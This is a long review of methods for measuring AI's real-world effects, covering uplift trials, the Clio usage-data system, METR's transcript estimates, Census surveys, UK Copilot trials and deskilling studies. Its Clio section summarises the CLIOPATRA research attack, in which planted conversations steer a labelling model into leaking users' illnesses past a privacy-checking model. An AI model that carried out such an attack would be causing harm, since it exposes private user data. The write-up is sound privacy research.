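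Outsiders can learn little from a result if they don't know how the company obtained it. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that companies' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or wrote a detailed plan. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full description of a dangerous task could help an attacker.

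McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies leave sensitive details out of their public reports but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Under their reporting standard, companies would name the exact model version, state which safeguards were active and say in advance what results would change their conclusions. Companies would also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, since a trial that finishes the day before a launch can hardly influence the decision.

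The standard from McCaslin and colleagues applies to chemistry and biology benchmarks. It offers only preliminary guidance for uplift studies, which need to report further details. Readers need to know who took part, how much they already knew about biology and AI, what the control group could use, and whether anyone broke the rules. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is just as important. A company that left it out could run a very small trial, find no significant effect and present this as evidence of safety.

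Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every new model. They suggest running one or a few large trials, perhaps shared among several organisations, to find exactly where AI helps novices. Researchers could then build a benchmark from those moments, using pictures, speech and text like those in the original trial, and test each new model on it. This would be much faster than recruiting hundreds of people, and more relevant than a test of biological facts. But a model could improve on the recorded problems without becoming more useful to a novice, who may make different mistakes when working with it. So researchers would have to repeat the trial from time to time to check that novices still succeed more often with higher-scoring models.

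## Records of how people use AI systems

Companies that run AI models can study how people use them without recruiting participants, because they already hold the conversations. These records, known as *usage data*, cover millions of people using AI for their own purposes. They also contain medical histories, business plans and private worries, and there are far too many for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, in which AI models read the conversations and staff see only groups and totals.

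### From conversations to totals

Clio works in six steps.

1. *Summarise.* A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. *Group.* A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard procedure called k-means then sorts them into groups.
3. *Remove small groups.* Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
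4. *Label.* A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. *Check.* Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. *Inspect.* Staff browse the results, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

Suppose a woman tells Claude her name and age and asks whether her new blood pressure tablets could be making her dizzy. The first model might write "asks about the side effects of a medicine". If 4,000 other people asked something similar, staff would see a group with a title like "Questions about side effects" and a count of 4,001.

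To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, since people may change topics partway through. Clio costs only about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

Researchers can also use models to answer harder questions about each transcript. In a January report on Claude's role in the economy, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge how complex each task was and how successfully Claude had handled it. These success judgments are a model's opinion of the transcript, so a conversation could easily look successful if Claude gave a confident wrong answer and the user thanked it and left.

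### Where private details can leak

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. But most of Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, and an outsider can write conversations that mislead the models.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could extract private information from Clio, using their own copy of the system filled with public chats and artificial medical ones. The hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. To do this, the attacker plants conversations designed to be grouped with the victim's and to make the labelling model reveal the illness. The attack worked for up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and the answers were almost always right. The model that checks summaries for private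 information missed major leaks.

An attack on the real system would be much harder. If a study samples one conversation in 100, it has a 99% chance of missing the victim's. The attacker would also have to plant thousands of conversations to get a few dozen into the sample. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. Testers it later hired could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations, which matters more now that Anthropic has begun letting outside researchers use Clio, under the new name Anthropic Insights. Practical obstacles probably protect most users from this attack, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they will.

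*Differential privacy* provides such a guarantee. Adding or removing one person's data can barely change the published results, usually because the system adds random noise to them. Tamkin and colleagues say this is difficult to apply to Clio because it produces written descriptions as well as counts. The noise would also obscure detail about small groups. If it typically shifts a count by 20, it makes no practical difference to a count of 10,000 conversations but makes a count of 30 almost meaningless.

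Removing small groups also loses detail. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is about caring for a parent with dementia. A sample of a million contains about 100 of these, enough to keep the group. But if researchers want separate results for each of the 50 US states, the average state has only two, and the topic disappears from nearly all of the state results. Lowering the minimum would restore the topic, but a summary of two conversations from Wyoming could identify someone.

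Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes reports that Anthropic now offers business customers on how their teams use Claude. The reports hide names by default, but a company can choose to show them. Even then, conversations about health, politics, religion or trade union activity count only towards the totals. Employees who know that their manager might see their names beside their requests may stop asking certain questions, and the records would then describe their use less accurately.

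### What companies have found

Anthropic publishes its results as the Anthropic Economic Index. Earlier editions used samples from a single week. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day in the spring of 2026. About 35% of conversations in its chat app and Cowork, one of its agent products, were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% were at weekends. The most common things Claude produced were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

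The product people use affects how much they leave to the AI. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app and Cowork, but a single human request in Claude Code. Part of the difference could come from who chooses each product, since people who write blog posts in a programming tool are probably unusual.

Claims about occupations need more caution because Anthropic matches each task to the occupation that usually does it. A teacher's request for help with a tax return, for example, is counted as accounting. Managers made up 23% of the Claude users who responded to the company's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions, which suggests that managers use Claude mostly for other tasks.

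OpenAI has studied both its chatbot and its agent. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified nearly half of ChatGPT prompts as "asking" for information or advice, a larger share than "doing", in which the user wants a piece of work completed. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that result with the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, which people mainly ask to carry out tasks. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

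Johnston and colleagues compare personal accounts, organisational accounts, and OpenAI staff. They measure output in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The table covers data up to 11 June 2026.

| Type of user | Share of active users who used Codex in 28 days | Codex's share of the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT produced | Share of Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during a week |
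|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% | 36.1% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% | 32.6% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% | 89.3% |

The first two columns give very different impressions of how widely agents are used, because a few heavy users produce most of the tokens. For example, if nine engineers each produced one page using only ChatGPT and a tenth produced 91 pages using only Codex, Codex would account for 91% of the pages even though only one of the ten engineers uses it. A company could truthfully quote the 91% to make agents sound widespread.

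Users also gave Codex larger tasks over time. A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI, using a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

This measure can rise when people send more requests, even if the typical request stays the same. If 1% of all requests are that long, a user who sends two a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one long request, and a user who sends 30 has a 26% chance. Use per person probably didn't grow fifteenfold in five months, so people very likely started giving Codex bigger jobs, though more frequent use may explain some of the increase.

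Large numbers in these records often measure activity and may greatly overstate its value. In June 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens as in November 2025. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure means that anyone achieved 45 or 50 times as much. The number of hours that agents run can also overstate how much they do, since agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

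### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR tried to turn records like these into an estimate of time saved. After its second trial ran into trouble because developers didn't want to work without AI, transcripts offered a cheaper alternative that didn't require anyone to give it up. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026, and calculated a figure for each person and day:

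time savings factor = estimated hours without AI ÷ hours spent with AI

For the hours with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute blocks and counted each block in which the person typed a message. It counted a block once even if the person was directing several agents. For the hours without AI, METR had GPT-4o shorten each transcript and GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed work, abandoned requests and time spent setting up agents.

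For example, if an engineer typed messages in 12 blocks, she spent two hours with AI. If GPT-5 estimated eight hours for what she finished, her factor for the day would be 4.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Developers in METR's trials did one task at a time, so the results may leave out some of the benefit of running agents in parallel. With only seven people, the link between parallel agents and higher factors could come from that one person's skills or type of work.

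METR checked 34 of GPT-5's estimates against estimates by its staff. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually longer. That is accurate enough to tell a factor of 10 from a factor of 1, but not a factor of 4 from a factor of 2. Measuring time in ten-minute blocks adds other errors. This method records no time for an engineer who reads code for half an hour without typing, and ten minutes for one who types a single short message.

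METR also asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, and all their answers were lower than the transcript estimates. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If people tend to overestimate the benefit, the transcript estimates are probably too high, since they exceed even the staff's own estimates.

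The factor also covers only work done with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the same work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the factor for the whole day is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. People also tend to use AI for the tasks on which they expect it to help most, so the factor is not a reliable estimate for the rest of their work.

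### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

A more basic problem is *task substitution*, when AI changes which tasks people do. Even perfect estimates of how long each task would have taken by hand would not solve it.

Suppose an engineer spends an hour with AI fixing a fault that would have taken four hours by hand, then another hour building a chart of her team's progress that would have taken ten. Her speedup factor is (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7, and her estimated time saving is 12 hours. That estimate is too high because without AI she would have fixed the fault but skipped the chart.

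She spent one hour on the chart but wouldn't have spent ten, so it was worth less than ten hours of her time and presumably at least one. Her gain from the chart is therefore between zero and nine hours. Adding the three hours she saved on the fault gives a total gain of between 3 and 12 hours, and the transcript method always gives the top of that range. If she would have spent at most two hours on the chart, the total gain is four hours. Her two hours with AI then produced work worth six hours of her time, a factor of 3 instead of 7.

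Tasks that people would not have done without AI seem to be common. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. One METR employee reviewed eight past pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. For these reasons, METR treats its factors as a rough upper limit on the real productivity gain, which it thinks was probably much lower but still positive.

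If a scientist uses AI to run a check she never had time for and it reveals a serious error, the check could be worth far more than the hours involved. She would have done it by hand if she had known what it would find. The limits in the example depend on people correctly judging a task's value in advance.

### Traces in public code

Outsiders can't see the companies' transcripts, but some signs of AI use are public. Hua's study of the Fable 5 suspension relied on the labels that Claude Code can add to a developer's work. Anyone can search for these labels in public GitHub projects.

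Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied METR's method to 7,524 pull requests from Codex's public code. Three models estimated how long each pull request would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. The share of these daily totals that exceeded 24 hours rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

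The first figure represents only two days out of 101, so the increase is clearer in later quarters, which include more days. The share rose from 1.0% at the end of 2025 to 5.1% in early 2026 and 8.2% after that. The 24-hour threshold is imprecise because, for the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. A "24-hour" day could therefore represent ten hours of work. Task substitution also affects these numbers, because without AI the engineers would have written less code or solved problems in simpler ways.

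Public labels can also show when someone started using an agent. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, started with 7.8 million code changes that named Claude as co-author. They followed 5,346 developers for 28 months and compared those who had started using Claude Code with those who started later. In the month of a developer's first labelled change, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two-thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu excluded every change that Claude had co-written.

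But a developer who decides to build an iPhone app in an unfamiliar language may install Claude Code for that purpose. The project would then explain both the new language and the use of AI. Quispe and Xu say their design can't rule this out, and they don't claim Claude Code caused the whole increase.

Labels are less useful for measuring how common AI use is. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, studied 25,264 pull requests by three well-known agents in 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. The typical project had only one or two of these pull requests in the three months, and in 42% of projects fewer than one contributor in 20 took part in any. The sample included only projects with at least one such pull request, so use across all popular projects would have been even lower by this measure.

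However, the measure misses a lot of AI-written code. A developer can turn the label off, or copy code from a chatbot and submit it under her own name, and most companies keep their code private. A rise in labelled changes might mean that more people are using agents, or that an update has made an agent label its work by default.

### Beyond the conversation

Usage data show what people ask AI systems to do, including tasks that the designers of a laboratory test may not have thought of. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, while the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Benchmark designers could use those sessions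 as a starting point for testing Claude on the work researchers give it.

With millions of conversations, companies can also find patterns too rare to show up in a trial. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation revealed the network, but the accounts' activity stood out when Clio grouped it together. Continuous records also show changes in use as they happen. Tax questions to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and fell sharply on 16 April.

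However, the records end when the user closes the program. Anthropic can count the people who asked Claude about their taxes but can't see whether they filed correct returns, how they would have done with an accountant instead, or what they also asked ChatGPT.

Comparisons between countries have similar gaps. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use is proportional to that population. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* gives scores of 6.40 for Australia and 0.14 for Haiti. Haitians very probably use AI less than Australians, but a country would also get a low score if its people preferred a rival chatbot or if many of them reached Claude through other companies' products. Clio's first study left out all business customers, so it could not show how AI was spreading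 through most workplaces.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by surveying users. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their conversations. All of them used Claude regularly, only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics. Those who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic found that long-standing users didn't account for the pattern, but without a suitable comparison group it couldn't tell whether delegating work makes people more optimistic or optimistic people delegate more.

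## Surveys of workers and firms

Anthropic could link survey answers to conversations only for people who already used Claude. A general survey of workers or firms can also count those who use a rival product or no AI at all. But it relies on self-reports, which are much more accurate for some questions than for others.

### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey represents all US employers except farms, and the Bureau publishes results every two weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys each group every 12 weeks.

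Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%, and attributes the increase to the new wording.

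The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, following an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The figures for the two later wordings come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

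| Two weeks ending | What the question asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 3 May 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.5% |
| 26 July 2026 | AI in any business function | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% |
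| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 25.0% |

The share using AI grew by about two-fifths in less than 11 months while the second question was in use. Someone who ignored the changes in wording would conclude that AI use had grown 2.5-fold in about a year.

The October revision changed the name and gave new examples of AI use, such as marketing and coding. The unfamiliar name might lead some firms to answer no, while the examples might remind others to answer yes. The share of firms reporting AI use fell slightly at first, but a different group of businesses had answered two weeks earlier, so it is fairer to compare each group with its own answers 12 weeks before. On that basis, AI use rose by 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points in the two surveys after the change, and by between 1.8 and 3.2 points in the six before it. The new wording therefore doesn't seem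 to have had a large effect, though it could have had a small one. The Bureau could measure the effect directly by giving each version to a random half of the same group.

Comparing firms' plans with their later AI use provides a rough check on their survey answers. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms told the U.S. Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. The later figures are close to that range or slightly above it.

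The share of firms that use AI can differ from the share of workers employed by those firms. If a town has nine shops with ten staff each and a factory with 110, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 55% of its workers are employed by a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when larger employers were given more weight. The 32% still doesn't measure how many workers use AI, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses it.

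The choice of sample can matter more than the wording of the questions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 people who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, which found that 86% used AI. In the Census survey, 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees did in the months up to early October. The questions may have differed too, but owners who join a business programme and later answer its survey are probably keener than most to try new tools. The Goldman Sachs report notes that its results describe only the businesses surveyed.

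### Asking how much AI helps

A manager can usually find out whether her firm used AI in the last two weeks, but she can only estimate how much it would have produced without AI. METR asked 349 technical workers this kind of hypothetical question between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using AI to do it for 19 months.

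METR asked about both the speed and value of people's work because of task substitution, which also affected its transcript estimates. An academic who uses AI to build a website in four hours instead of 120 could report a large gain in speed, even if the site is worth little to her.

The median answer for speed was 3, meaning work would have taken three times as long without AI. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The median answers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

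Someone who says she would have needed two months should also say she could have produced half the value in one month. But people's answers to the two questions differed noticeably, which suggests that at least one question was hard to answer.

Workers struggle to estimate how much time AI saves them, mainly because they normally do a task only once. After finishing it with AI, a worker has to imagine doing it without AI, including the mistakes she would have made and the documents she would have had to read. Because she already knows the solution, she may underestimate how long this would have taken. If she has used AI for a year or more, she may also have forgotten how long such work used to take.

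A worker who is asked how much AI speeds up her work has to decide which tasks to count. METR points out that the question can refer to the tasks she would have done anyway or to those she actually did with AI. The second reading usually gives a larger speedup because it includes tasks she would not have done without AI.

A larger survey measures people's beliefs more precisely, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as the one developers made about their speed in METR's first trial. METR's survey also asked people about March 2025, around the time of that trial. Their median answer was that AI had then multiplied the value of their work by 1.3, close to what the developers in the trial had believed about their speed.

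METR gives several other reasons for doubt. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans slightly towards thinking that its staff were more accurate because they knew about the trial, but they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

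METR considers people's stated willingness to pay weak evidence of large gains. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay, and METR relied on Claude's estimates of salaries. Changes over time may be more informative than any single answer. On one question about value, the median was 2 for March 2026 and the forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. METR wants to survey the same people again to see whether their forecasts match what they later report.

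Executives report much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

These answers may be compatible with METR's. If three programmers in a firm of 100 people double their output, the firm's total output might rise by about 3%, which an executive could easily miss or attribute to something else. The executives also had to imagine their firms without AI, so their answers don't show that the effect was zero.

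### The UK government's Copilot trials

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 staff in 12 UK government organisations had licences from October to December 2024. Two participating departments published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

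| | Government Digital Service | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| People who answered | 7,115 users | 300 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Method | Users chose a range for the time they saved each day | Users kept a diary of tasks for a week and estimated how long each would have taken without Copilot | The department compared users' and non-users' answers about eight routine tasks |
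| Estimated saving | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours for drafting a document to −0.6 hours for scheduling | 19 minutes a day |

The 26-minute figure from the cross-government trial is less precise than it looks because users chose from options ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service replaced each range with its midpoint, except the highest, which it counted as 60 minutes. The trial also had no comparison group.

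Frequent users also seem to have been more likely to answer. Only 2% of respondents said they hadn't used Copilot at all, but Microsoft's records show that about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't respond had saved no time, the average saving would have been about nine minutes. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on people who didn't answer.

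The Department for Business and Trade asked more careful questions. For every task in the diary, users said whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task without it. If either answer was no, the department counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose an official spends half an hour generating an image that she thinks would have taken two hours by hand. She appears to save 1.5 hours, but if she would not have made the image without Copilot, the department records a loss of half an hour.

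This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on images into a 0.5-hour loss. It gives no value to work people would otherwise have skipped, so it probably understates the benefit, whereas METR's transcript method overstates it.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in about 13 minutes on average, compared with 42 for the others, and scored higher for quality. But they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although people had recorded savings on that kind of work in the diaries. They made slides faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those without Copilot. The department concludes that biased reporting had little effect on its estimates of time saved. The sessions can't support that conclusion,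 because at most three people in each group did any one task, and the department says that two of the four results conflicted with the diaries.

The department's evaluation of Copilot found no robust evidence that saving time had improved productivity. This doesn't show that Copilot failed to improve productivity, because productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, with no measurements from before the trial. Some staff used the time they saved for more strategic work, while others attended training or went for a walk at lunchtime.

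The Department for Work and Pensions had a large comparison group, but the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. To reduce selection bias, it adjusted for grade, age, type of job and other characteristics. This gave an estimated saving of 10 to 12 minutes, which rose to 19 when the department also adjusted for interest in AI. The department argues that people keen on AI would otherwise spend longer on these tasks. That may be true, but it asked about their interest only after they had used Copilot, which could have changed their answers. The estimate is not very secure, because this one adjustment nearly doubled it.

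The meaning of the 19-minute figure is also unclear. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes a day and average 19, so the headline figure appears to be the saving on a typical task. The estimates add up to 155 minutes a day for someone who does all eight tasks, which is hard to believe, since only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the 19 minutes with the Government Digital Service's 26.

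Surveys are a good way to find out how many people and firms use AI and, if the question stays the same, whether use is growing. On their own, they are a poor way to measure the size of AI's effects, which also requires a fair comparison group and some record of the work itself.

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 of its 1,000 Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff, to make the users more representative. If it had also tracked the work of these people and of similar staff who weren't chosen, it could have run a randomized trial at little extra cost. It would still have needed to ask people about their experience. One user with a hearing disability told interviewers that with Copilot taking notes, they could sip water in a meeting without worrying about missing something, a benefit that a measure of output would probably not have picked up.

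## Studies that follow users over time

*Longitudinal studies* measure each person at least twice, much as the Census Bureau can compare a group of firms' answers with those the same group gave 12 weeks earlier. They can show whether people who use AI gain or lose skill, come to depend on it, or become lonelier, while a single session shows only how someone is doing that day.

To measure skill, researchers have to separate *assisted performance*, which is how well people work with AI, from *retained ability*, which is how well they work after it is taken away. For example, a trainee translator might score 60 out of 100 on her own and 80 with AI. After a year of using AI, she might score 85 with it and 55 without it. An employer who sees only her assisted work would think she had improved, even though her unassisted score had fallen by five points.

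The full harm may be larger than her five-point drop, because trainees normally improve. If similar trainees who worked without AI rose from 60 to 70, using AI left her 15 points behind them. Measuring the ten points she failed to gain requires a comparison group.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested how practising maths with AI affects later performance without it, in classes with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practised with GPT Base, a plain version of GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards and guided them through the steps of a problem. A control group practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

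| Group | Practice score compared with the control group | Exam score compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Little difference |

The experiment was randomized, so it supports the claim that practising with plain GPT-4 caused the lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a crutch. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm, but a 127% gain in practice didn't produce a clear gain in the exam. Students with AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

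Adults can lose out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand Trio's main ideas. Programmers need these skills to check an AI's work.

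The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and the published figures imply a 95% interval from about 1 to 7 points. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap was widest on finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, and fixing them was probably good practice.

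Random assignment supports a causal claim here too, but only for the first hour of learning. The session averaged 58.5 minutes, so the trial can't show whether the AI group would have caught up on their next project or fallen further behind.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
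|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so this is only weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided which students got the tutor.

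Testing people before they get AI can reduce this problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last phase. The first scores let researchers compare people who started out equally good at the puzzles, but researchers still can't rule out that people who ask for help are less patient or less interested.

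### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

Students and new programmers who use AI may fail to gain a skill, and experts may lose one they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 their four centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

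The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Their main measure was the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall, but the study is observational and doesn't establish that AI caused it. The study has no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89). But adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination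 was unknown for 37% of patients.

The doctors also seem to have become much busier after AI was introduced. The study includes 795 examinations from before and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI, even though it leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the change. Rushed doctors may find fewer adenomas even if AI has not affected their skill.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Scientific American reports that the researchers suggest people used to AI can become less motivated and focused without it. A doctor who expects a marker on the screen might look less carefully when it is off, but recover within a week if the AI were permanently removed. To distinguish lost attention from lost skill, researchers would have to keep measuring after the removal. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the study, told the magazine that more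 studies are needed to confirm the effect.

A loss of this kind would also distort randomized trials. Suppose the doctors find adenomas in 30% of examinations with AI. That is 7.6 points above their current rate of 22.4% without it, but only 1.6 points above the 28.4% they managed before AI arrived. Any trial in which the same people alternate between working with and without AI could therefore overstate the benefit. METR's trials of programmers had that design, so they would be affected if the developers' unaided skills had already declined.

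### Loneliness and attachment over four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that 981 people completed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended), all using GPT-4o. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

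The researchers' revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, changes their account of the assigned conditions and reports no significant effects from any of them. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

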